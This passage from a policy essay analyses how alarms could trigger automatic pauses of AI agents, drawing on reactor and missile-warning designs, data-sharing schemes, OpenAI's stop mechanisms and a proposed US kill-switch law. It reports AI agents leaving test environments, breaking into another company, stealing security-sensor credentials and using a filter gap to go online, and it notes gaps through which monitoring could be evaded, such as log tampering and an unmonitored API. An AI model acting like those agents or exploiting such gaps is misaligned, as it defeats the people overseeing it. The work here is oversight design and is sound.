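Reactors measure each dangerous quantity with several sensor channels, and they usually shut down, or "trip", when enough channels detect a dangerous level of any one quantity. Combustion Engineering's system has ten types of trip, including high pressure, low coolant flow and excessive power. In an example from the NRC manual, a steam generator slowly leaks steam into the surrounding building. One channel detects high pressure in the building, and another detects low pressure in the steam generator. The reactor keeps running because the two alarms concern different quantities. It trips when a second channel also detects low pressure in the steam generator.

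In the typical Westinghouse design that Eide and colleagues describe, however, one of 16 types of trip requires two different conditions. The water in a steam generator must be low, and the flow of steam out must not match the flow of water in.

Working copies of the same sensor should agree, apart from small errors, but different signals can disagree even when all of them work, because an emergency may affect only one. If an employee steals a model's weights, an outbound-data alarm may go off while the monitor of the model's reasoning correctly detects nothing wrong. A rule that required both alarms would not trigger a pause, and more reliable sensors would not help.

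### False alarms in missile warning

The US missile warning system uses different kinds of sensor to confirm a launch. Satellites detect its heat, and radars track the missile in flight. Something that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar too, so missile warning is a closer model than a reactor for combining different AI signals.

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a GAO report to the US Congress, found that test data had accidentally entered the live system at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command responsible for the warnings. Officials took only three minutes to recognise the mistake, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

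Three more false alarms followed in 1980, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, traces all three to one component of NORAD's computer system. The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. The first alarm lasted six seconds and the second about 30 minutes. Engineers then changed the software to recognise the error, but it did not immediately do so when the error recurred on 6 June.

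Having two kinds of sensor did not prevent these alarms, because they came from the computers that processed and passed on the warnings. Staff could still check with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no attack. This check was useful because it bypassed the faulty part. The GAO later noted that NORAD had added redundant systems but that false events had continued (GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

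During the 1980 alarms, bomber crews started their engines, according to Time. The magazine also quotes Brown's assurance that ambiguous computer information would not lead to "irretrievable actions." Starting an engine needs less confirmation than launching a missile because it is easy to reverse, and most AI pauses are closer to starting an engine in this respect.

### A two-out-of-three rule for AI

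An authority could pause a group of agents when any two of these alarms were active for the same group:

- **Outbound data:** the agents send data to an address that is not on an approved list.
- **Monitoring alert:** an automated monitor flags severe misbehaviour in the agents' reasoning or actions.
- **Outside report:** another organisation reports an attack, with evidence such as a stolen password that links it to the group.

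The rule also needs a time window, because the alarms will rarely arrive at the same moment. Let a, b and c be the number of false alarms a year from each signal, and w the time in years that an alarm stays active. If the false alarms are independent and fairly rare,

false pauses a year ≈ 2w × (ab + ac + bc)

Each pair counts twice because either alarm can come first.

Suppose the outbound-data alarm and the monitor each give four false alarms a year, and outside reports give two. In a real emergency, the three signals raise an alarm in time in 80, 70 and 30 per cent of cases. If they are independent, different rules give these results:

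| Rule | False pauses a year | Emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm | 10 | 96% |
| Any two within a day | 0.18 | 67% |
| Any two within a week | 1.2 | 67% |
| All three within a day | Less than 0.001 | 17% |

Requiring two alarms within a day reduces false pauses from ten a year to about one every six years, but raises the share of missed emergencies from 4 to 33 per cent. Since short pauses are less disruptive, an operator could pause a group for an hour after one alarm and extend the pause only if a second alarm follows.

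The detection figures assume that both alarms arrive within the window, which is optimistic for outside reports. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop its agents. A one-day window would not have connected the two, and a one-week window would have connected them only after the intrusion was over. The disclosure also did not name OpenAI, so it would not have met the rule's requirement for linking evidence. Without better monitoring inside OpenAI, the rule would have prevented little of that attack.

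### What the signals share

The calculation treats the three signals as independent, but some of them would share equipment, staff or information:

| Pair of signals | What they may share | How both could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound data and monitoring alert | The developer's logs and security staff | An agent with administrator access changes the logs |
| Alerts from two companies' monitors | The AI model that does the monitoring | Both overlook the same deception |
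| Monitoring alert and outside report | The developer's own warning | The warning prompts the report, so one finding counts twice |
| Outbound data and outside report | A cloud provider's network records | A fault in the records misidentifies the source |

A single failure that disables several alarms could reduce detection. Suppose that in one emergency out of ten, agents tamper with the developer's logs and silence both the outbound-data alarm and the monitor. Only the outside report remains, so the two-alarm rule cannot start a pause. Overall detection drops from 67 to 61 per cent. If the most capable agents were better at tampering, the drop would be larger for them, and they may be the agents that most need stopping.

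False alarms can also have a common cause. A newly installed tool might contact an unapproved address, and the monitor might then flag the same connection as an escape attempt. If this happened with one in ten false outbound-data alarms, it would add 0.4 false pauses a year under the one-day rule, raising the rate from 0.18 to nearly 0.6.

To keep the signals separate, the developer could count outbound data on network equipment that its agents cannot control, and a victim could report directly to the authority rather than through the developer. As with the missile alarms, a check is most useful if it does not rely on the same parts as the first signal. The authority would need to record where each piece of evidence came from, or it could mistake a repeat of one warning for a second, independent one.

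The rule should also treat missing data as an alarm, as a reactor does with a loss of power. If the outbound-data feed failed, either of the other two alarms could then start a pause on its own. Those two produce a combined six false alarms a year, so a day-long failure would carry about a 1.6 per cent risk of a needless pause. That risk is tolerable for an occasional repair, but a feed that was often down would undermine the rule. An attacker who could interrupt two feeds at once could also force a pause.

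### Where AI companies could copy reactors more closely

For some AI signals, several instruments can measure the same thing and vote. A data centre could measure traffic on one outbound link with a network switch, a firewall and a separate tap on the cable, preferably from different manufacturers. If two of the three detected a forbidden transfer, the link could close without waiting for a monitoring alert or an outside report. Reactors use the same design, taking several measurements of one dangerous quantity without needing a different quantity to confirm it.

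Running four copies of one AI monitor would be much less useful, because their shared training will often lead them to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy misses 10 per cent of emergencies. Two-out-of-four voting would cut the miss rate to 0.4 per cent if the copies were independent, but only to about 5 per cent if half the misses were shared. Monitors built on different models would probably share fewer mistakes, though the developer would have to measure this by testing them on the same attacks.

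## Who holds the data and how quickly it can be shared

A two-out-of-three rule works only if somebody receives all three alarms within the rule's time window. Companies, victims and governments each hold part of the data, and each decides what to share under its own laws and contracts.

### What each holder can observe

| Holder | What it can observe | How fresh the data is | What it cannot observe | What allows or limits sharing |
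|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Requests, reasoning and actions on their own services | Seconds to about an hour | Rivals' services, downloaded copies, most effects on victims | Customer terms, agreements between companies |
| Cloud providers | Jobs, chip use, customers' identities | Seconds for job logs, up to a day for billing | The purpose of a job | Customer contracts, court orders |
| Chip makers | Sales and first buyers | Weeks or months | Resold chips, and what any chip is running | Sales contracts, export rules |
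| Network operators | Addresses and amounts of traffic | Minutes | Encrypted content | Customer terms, cybersecurity law |
| Electricity companies | A site's total power draw | 15 to 30 minutes for ordinary billing meters | The type of work, and who ordered it | Supply contracts, local rules on customer data |
| Victims of attacks | Break-ins, stolen passwords, attackers' addresses | Minutes to weeks, depending on when they notice | The model behind the attack, and its operator | Mostly their own choice, within privacy law |
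| Governments | Incident reports, intelligence, some test results | Days to months | Live activity inside companies | Secrecy and confidentiality rules |

US law lets communications and remote-computing providers voluntarily give a customer's messages to the government if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A developer could probably use this provision to report a planned attack on a hospital, but it would be harder to use for reporting an agent that had merely left its test environment.

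Developers have the most detailed data. Somani and colleagues note that detection currently relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited validation by third parties.

Even a developer has records of only part of what happens once an agent acts on other organisations' systems. Suppose an agent runs on chips rented from one cloud company, steals a password, and uses it to enter a hospital's server through a machine at a second cloud company. The developer has the agent's reasoning but may not know that the break-in succeeded. The first cloud company's records show an authorised job with normal chip use, and the second's show a new customer. The hospital's records show a login with a valid password from an unfamiliar address. Only the password and the address appear in more than one of these records.

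Matching records by time alone would not work. If 1,000 organisations each reported two attacks a year, there would be about 5.5 reports a day, so any alarm from a developer would have about 11 unrelated reports within a day on either side of it. A shared identifier removes nearly all of these coincidences. In July 2026, matching credentials served as that identifier and linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's.

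### Open-weight models and private data centres

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer receives no requests and has no account to block. Users can also modify the model unmonitored, which Somani and colleagues list as an obstacle to early warning. A library such as Hugging Face can count downloads, but one download can supply thousands of running copies.

The most capable open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model can carry out a dangerous attack today, an open one may be able to within months, and no developer would have a record of the attack.

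A feed that relied on developers would miss emergencies involving privately run open-weight models. If these made up 30 per cent of emergencies and developers' monitors detected 80 per cent of the rest, the feed would catch 56 per cent overall. If victims' reports revealed 30 per cent of the open-weight cases, adding them would raise the total to 65 per cent.

When someone rents chips, the cloud provider can supply some of the missing data. In a private data centre, the owner has the job logs, chip counters and network records, while an outsider may have only the electricity bill and the traffic on the cables leaving the site. Small operations are even harder to find, because a server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, or 0.01 per cent of the power of a 100-megawatt site.

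Large developers that own their data centres have a similar advantage over outsiders, because no separate cloud provider has job records to compare with theirs.

### Designing a shared feed

An alarm message could be a few hundred bytes long and contain:

- the act observed, chosen from a shared list
- the times when the act took place, when a monitor detected it and when the message left
- identifiers that other holders may also have, such as an internet address
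- the agents or job involved, and who is able to stop them
- whether the activity is continuing
- the origin of the evidence

As with severity levels, companies would have to agree on what each entry means. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the EU's regulator still uses definitions that partly come from AI providers and are hard to compare.

Senders would also need synchronised clocks. If two clocks can each be wrong by five minutes, nobody can tell which of two events came first when they are less than ten minutes apart, and an attack might appear to precede the command that caused it. US stock exchanges have to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, but for AI agents, accuracy to within a second would usually be enough.

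Each sender could prove where a message came from by attaching a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. This would stop an outsider from sending a false alarm in a company's name, but a company could still sign false data, and an agent could still steal the key. The agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems obtained credentials for its security sensors, so the signing key should be on separate hardware that agents cannot reach.

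The age of a combined reading is the sum of several delays:

total delay = detection + approval + transmission + calculation

Transmission and calculation take seconds at most. If a monitor needs 30 minutes to detect a problem and lawyers need two days to approve the message, approval accounts for 99 per cent of the delay. The message would therefore have to go out automatically, with lawyers approving the list of data fields beforehand. Senders should also transmit a signal every minute when nothing is wrong, because otherwise a broken connection would look the same as a period without problems.

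A central body would then match identifiers, apply the voting rule and contact whoever can stop the activity. It would need an up-to-date directory of who controls each shutdown mechanism. It would also need a backup. When the data processor for Nasdaq-listed shares failed on 22 August 2013, trading in all of them stopped for about three hours.

### Stock prices, cyber threats and nuclear tests

Three established systems show how much speed depends on who has to take part:

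| System | Members | Duty to send data | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock-price processors | All US stock exchanges, plus off-exchange trades through an industry regulator | Yes | Under a thousandth of a second after the data arrives |
| Industry cyber-threat centres | Companies in more than 20 US sectors | Usually none | Minutes for automatic lists, days for written analysis |
| Nuclear-test-ban network | 187 states that have signed the treaty | Host states let stations transmit automatically | One to two hours for the first automatic estimate |

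The stock-price system is fast because every member must send the same few numbers in the same format. The exchanges were already recording those numbers for their own business, and a regulator can punish them if they fail to report. AI companies have no agreed set of numbers to report.

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) exchange data on cyber threats, including the addresses attackers use, samples of malicious software and advice. Computers can pass on this data within minutes, but membership is usually voluntary and sharing can be fragile. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of items shared through the US government's automatic channel had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022.

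The test-ban network is closer to what distrustful states might accept for AI. Its stations measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive material, and send their data to a centre in Vienna. After North Korea's test in February 2013, member states had an automatic estimate of its location and strength in just over an hour. A station in Japan did not detect radioactive gas from the test until 55 days later. The centre calculates what happened, but states decide for themselves whether it was a nuclear test, a step that an automatic pause would have to remove.

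Distant seismic stations can detect an underground nuclear explosion without the cooperation of the country responsible. A runaway AI agent produces no comparable signal, so a network for monitoring AI would need sensors inside data centres or on their cables. The nuclear test-ban treaty has never entered into force, but its monitoring network still operates, which suggests that states can build shared monitoring before they agree on every obligation.

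### What companies exchange in late 2026

Since March 2025, six members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share safety information. They are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They exchange information on flaws in models' safeguards, threats to the models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their monitoring systems and preparing for incidents.

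The agreement is a legal model that a shared feed could copy, but its three categories do not include routine readings such as traffic or chip use. An agent's escape might qualify as evidence of a dangerous capability. The Forum reports concrete security improvements in the first year but does not say how many exchanges took place or how fast they were. Nvidia, SpaceX and the Chinese developers are not members. The Forum plans to admit more companies and to explore sharing with governments.

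In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced they would also use the Forum to share information on Chinese-linked industrial espionage (FDD, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft*, 2026). This could help one company recognise an attempted theft of model weights that another had already seen.

The US government has tried to create a wider exchange. In January 2025, CISA (2025) released voluntary procedures for sharing information about cybersecurity threats to AI. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for a dedicated threat-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan made the White House's cyber office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards jointly responsible for it. In February 2026, a CISA official described the project as an "ongoing policy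 dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the IT industry's existing centre, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing centres could do this work. Using them would save time, since they already have members and secure channels.

### What governments receive

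In the summer of 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it has kept the framework secret. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents. The administration declined to produce key ones despite a September agreement (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages and including the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)).

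The group had also asked for the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse, and for the names of the framework's "trusted partners". Secrecy may protect details that an attacker could exploit, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the clearinghouse receives live data. Other companies and governments also cannot adopt a format they have never seen.

In September, six companies signed a White House commitment to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, which President Trump called "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Each company is supposed to have an internal safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, but Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model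 safety’* notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An audit could test whether a company's alarms are reliable, but it would come far too late to trigger a pause.

Companies also committed in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence.

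The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Two rival bills would rely on independent organisations instead. An evaluator on site could question staff and examine logs within minutes, much faster than waiting for an incident report. To monitor agents continuously after that testing, evaluators would also need access to live alerts.

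Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the bill the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists incident reporting and greater transparency among the duties the legislation would impose.

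Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena. Document requests would help investigators after an alarm, but they cannot provide minute-by-minute readings.

### Obstacles to sharing

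Prompts can contain medical questions, business plans and other private material, so users have good reason to object if companies send them to a central body. An alarm can omit the text and include only a code for the act, a time and an identifier. The identifier can still be personal data, since an internet address may lead to a household, so the central body would need to delete it after a short period. Privacy is a much weaker objection to sharing alarms about a developer's own internal agents, which have no outside users. The agents behind the July attack were internal, so sharing could sensibly start with alarms about such agents.

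Trade secrets are harder to separate from the signal. A jump in chip use may reveal a new training run, and a fall in traffic may reveal that customers are leaving. Delaying the data would protect these secrets but make it useless for a trigger. A company could report how many standard deviations a reading is above its usual level, which would hide the size of its business but not the timing of a surge. It could also send the figure only to the central body, with limits on its use like those in the Forum's agreement.

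Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other, particularly about output. A 2015 US law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the law's long-term renewal had stalled, and that a draft AI bill would extend it until 2035. Its protection is better suited to sharing stolen passwords and hostile addresses than the size of a training run. It also doesn't cover an agreement among competitors to stop selling a service, which would need its own legal basis. Sending readings to a public body would reduce the antitrust risk, because the companies would not see one another's figures.

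Each message, like an incident report, may become evidence in court. OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Duball, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report. The Forum is an industry body with an interest in that conclusion, but companies do have this incentive. A law could bar plaintiffs from using the shared message while leaving the company's original logs open to courts. An automatic trigger would still blur the line the Forum wants to keep between sharing and reporting, because a shared reading could immediately harm the company that sent it.

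Distrust between states extends to the sensors themselves. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that buyers' H20 chips could be tracked or switched off remotely (CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported AI chips. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that checking chips' locations would make smuggling harder, more expensive and easier to detect. A technology industry group argues in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate would push important customers towards other suppliers. Both effects are plausible. A chip that also reported its workload would probably provoke more suspicion than one that reported only its location.

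A jointly run network would partly answer this objection because no single government would control the data. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it. The EU supports the plan, but the United States opposes international regulation of AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Without the United States, home to most of the leading developers, the body would have to rely heavily on reports from victims and network operators.

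### Sharing only alarms or encrypted totals

Companies could avoid many of these obstacles by sending only a yes or no for each signal. This reveals very little, but it discards weak evidence. Suppose three companies each have a reading two standard deviations above normal, and each sends an alarm at 3.1. None of them would send one. If the readings are independent, their combined strength is

(2 + 2 + 2) / √3 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations

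which is well above the same threshold. Sending each reading rounded down to a whole number would preserve this result and reveal only slightly more.

Encryption allows companies to calculate a total without showing anyone their own figures. In one method, each company splits its figure into random parts, keeps one and gives the others away. Here three companies are running 40,000, 70,000 and 25,000 agents, shown in thousands:

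| Company | True figure | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90 | −75 | 25 |
| B | 70 | −20 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 25 | 15 | 50 | −40 |
| Sum of the parts | 135 | 85 | 35 | 15 |

Each company publishes only the sum in its own column. The three sums add up to 135,000, the correct total. No company learns another's figure if the parts are drawn from a large enough range. The method needs at least three companies, because with only two, each could find the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

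The total no longer shows which company's figure changed. If company C's agents doubled to 50,000, the total would rise by only 19 per cent, and the central body would not know which company to pause. More elaborate encryption can compare each hidden figure with a threshold and reveal a company's name only if its figure is above the threshold. This takes more computing and prior agreement on the threshold, but it identifies the company, which is the information most needed for a pause.

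To compare internet addresses with another organisation privately, a company might replace each one with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. But the older and still common type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer testing a billion a second could find the original in about four seconds. The two organisations can instead use private set intersection, which reveals only the entries on both lists.

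None of these methods shows whether the original figure was true. A company that entered 25,000 agents when it was running 50,000 would still produce a valid encrypted total, and encryption would make the false entry harder for an auditor to find. Tamper-resistant counters could sign each figure before encryption, but every member company would need to install them.

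## From alarm to pause in company rules and proposed laws

An alarm can reach the right people within seconds and still stop nothing. A rule or a law has to connect it to a shutdown mechanism, and companies and lawmakers have come up with four ways to do this. They differ most in what happens if nobody responds:

| Link | How it works | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate action | Software stops the activity when the signal crosses its threshold | The activity has already stopped |
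| Timed veto | Staff have a fixed time to show that the alarm is false | The activity stops at the deadline, but only if software enforces it |
| Official's order | An official weighs the evidence and orders a company to stop | The activity continues |
| Lapsing licence | Chips or jobs need regular permission to keep running | The activity stops when the last permission expires |

Most of the proposed laws rely on an official's order, which is not an automatic pause because it needs a new human decision each time.

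### Stopping at once

Some emergencies develop too quickly for people to meet before responding. A terabyte of model weights can be transferred out over a fast link in 13 minutes, and the number of agents in a surge can double in ten. After the July attack, OpenAI wrote that preventing future incidents would require safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

OpenAI already stops some of its customers' agents automatically. According to its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitoring can block further steps in a conversation if it can recognise which requests belong together. Otherwise it can alert the customer but does not stop the conversation. Requests made through the Chat Completions interface fall outside this monitoring, although other safety checks still apply. A customer could therefore avoid this automatic stop by using Chat Completions.

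Even an immediate stop can come too late. This monitor runs alongside the agent without approving each step, so the agent may complete an action before the monitor reacts. OpenAI warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions.

The main weakness of immediate action is that nobody checks the alarm first. A false alarm in OpenAI's API can make a customer lose a whole task, because the API has no general way to resume a stopped conversation. That justifies a higher threshold than in the company's internal monitor for long sessions, where the user can resume after a false alarm.

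### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

Under OpenAI's August 2026 rule, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The August rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff who had traced the network scanning to an evaluation saw no need to stop it. If the rule had applied and the alert had been top priority, they would have had to show that the alert was false. They could not have done so because the scanning was real.

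The waiting time is worthwhile if the needless pauses it avoids would cost more than the harm it allows:

false alarms cleared a year × cost of a needless pause > real alarms a year × extra harm during the wait

With the threshold at 3.1 standard deviations, the hourly signal in the earlier example gives 8.8 false alarms and 0.09 real ones a year. Suppose a needless pause costs $1 million, and staff who have half an hour to check each alarm clear 80 per cent of the false ones in time. The delay then saves about $7 million a year, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than about $78 million to the harm in a real emergency. The theft of a leading model's weights could easily cost more than that. The calculation also assumes that staff never clear a real alarm by mistake.

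The rule fails mainly because it depends on people who are "expected" to act. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a case from 20 September in which an agent in training used a gap in the network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the August rule allows for a top-priority alarm.

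In this case, as at the Salem nuclear plant, the signal worked but the mechanism failed. Salem's operators stepped in within seconds, while OpenAI's staff took hours. Acknowledging an alarm shows only that somebody has seen it, so the timer should keep running until someone clears the alarm or confirms that the activity has stopped.

OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months, and that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Outsiders could not check whether this condition was met.

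Control Room, OpenAI's central system for stopping research jobs, makes the link less dependent on staff. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the monitors can either raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. A stop works as follows:

1. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
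3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. OpenAI wants to make it instant. The system covers all research jobs that use the company's most advanced models, and OpenAI is extending it to others. But the system stops only the model's output, so a program that an agent already started on another machine might keep running.

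### Permission that expires

A shutdown command works only if it reaches the machine and someone there obeys it. Requiring each chip to have a licence that expires unless renewed avoids both problems, because an authority can stop the chip by not renewing it. An agent that blocked incoming commands could not keep the chip running past the expiry date unless it could also forge a licence.

In Hall's article, Nitzberg suggests sending a message to every data-centre chip once a minute. Under a 2024 proposal described on Slashdot, a regulator would periodically renew each chip's licence, and the chip's producer would run the system. A chip with an expired or invalid licence would stop working or slow down.

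The length of the licence determines both the detection-to-stop delay and the number of accidental stops. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips and one renewal in ten million fails by chance:

| Licence lasts | Average wait for a stop | Longest wait | Chips stopped by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 14 a day |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1 every 4 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 1 every 100 days |
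| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1 every 8 years |

Fourteen stopped chips a day would be a nuisance for a service that can move requests to other chips, but could repeatedly interrupt a training run that needs all its chips at once. Trying each renewal several times before the licence expires would prevent most of these stops.

If the authority went offline, retries would not help, and every chip would stop when its licence ran out, including those that hospitals and security teams rely on. The 2024 proposal also warns that criminals could attack the switch. A longer licence would give the authority more time to repair its systems, but would make the pause too slow for a fast emergency.

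### The AI Kill Switch Act

Unlike the other links, an official can combine evidence from different companies, weigh the damage a shutdown would do to the electricity grid, respond to an emergency that no rule anticipated, and overrule a company that would rather keep going. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, tells Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even if it is trivial to build, because stopping a system would disrupt their operations and hurt their competitive position.

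The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, would give this power to the US Secretary of Homeland Security. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and make it available to others, so a developer that kept all its models to itself would be exempt.

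Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The four kinds of covered incident do unevenly on the tests for a trigger signal:

| Covered incident | Measurable | Timely | Hard to spoof | Few false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one | Yes, if operators log each instruction and check the result | Only after someone has tried to shut the system down | Partly, since an agent could falsely report that it had stopped | Mostly, though a program that hangs can look like resistance |
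| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage | Deaths, yes; damage, only slowly | No | Yes | Yes, once investigators know the cause |
| A system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Poorly, because someone has to judge what the system hid | Sometimes | No, because successful concealment raises no alarm | No, because there is no minimum severity |
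| Loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | Well for unauthorised access to its own weights, poorly for goals in general | Often | Partly | No, because minor misbehaviour can qualify |

Many of the 44 incidents that METR documented inside AI companies could arguably meet the bill's definitions of concealment or loss of control, but few would justify a government order. The bill deals with this by leaving the decision to the secretary, who "may" act and must keep the response proportionate. The definitions would work badly as automatic triggers.

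The requirement that an incident "has occurred" also means the secretary can order a stop only after an incident, not before. The bill does ask the secretary to consider making companies build a graded set of responses for use when there is a "credible risk" of an incident.

Under the bill, a wrongly ordered pause could last for days. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. At the illustrative cost of $24 million a day, a five-day wait would cost the company $120 million. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The bill sets no date or condition for ending an order.

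The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day, so a company losing $24 million a day to a pause would save money by paying the fine, unless a court forced it to comply.

### Whether the July attack would have qualified

All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI attributes the July attack to its agents' attempts to complete cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company could therefore argue that the act did not apply.

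The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled, so both sides have an argument.

If the exclusion did not apply, the attack would best fit loss of control, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company. There is no public sign that the attack came close to causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The internal research model, which mainly drove the attack, would also have to meet the bill's $100 million threshold for computing power.

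Even so, an order would have achieved little, because by the time anyone connected the attack to OpenAI, the intrusion was over and the company was already stopping its evaluations.

The exclusion for testing could have perverse results. Training may not count as testing, so the incident on 20 September, when an agent sent questions to a chatbot, might be a loss of control, while an attack on another company during an evaluation might not. Lawmakers could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts outside the test environment.

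### Discretion and fixed rules

The Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. That law contains no trigger written for AI emergencies. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument in the legal publication Lawfare that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

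Because the government had discretion, it could act three days after the public release. A fixed rule might have worked worse. A rule requiring the withdrawal of every model whose safeguards had been bypassed would probably have removed many of the leading models, since researchers often find such flaws. But without a published threshold, Anthropic could not test beforehand whether its models would trigger an order, and its competitors could not tell whether they would receive the same order for the same flaw.

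In another Lawfare article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. A fixed rule has to answer all three questions before an emergency, while companies and the public can still challenge the answers. An official with broad discretion can wait until the day of the order to decide what to shut off and whether doing so is justified.

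Supporters of discretion can reply that the people who write a rule know even less about a particular emergency than the official who faces it. Nitzberg points out that decision-makers may have to act before they have all the information. A fixed rule would settle in advance what to do in that case, though it would not supply the missing information. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, also quoted by Hall, thinks kill switches cannot work unless companies already have the right policies in place.

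How officials use their discretion also depends on who holds office. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. That month, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". An administration with this view might not order a pause even if the evidence were strong, while another might use the same power to punish a company it disliked. Some critics consider any such switch too dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) calls the scenarios behind the AI Kill Switch Act science fiction.

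The more a pause would stop, the more discretion is reasonable in deciding whether to trigger it. If a rule suspends one agent for an hour, a mistake does little harm and speed matters more than judgement. Withdrawing a model from millions of users calls for more judgement, because nobody can yet write a threshold that would reliably justify it.

### Other proposals and their status

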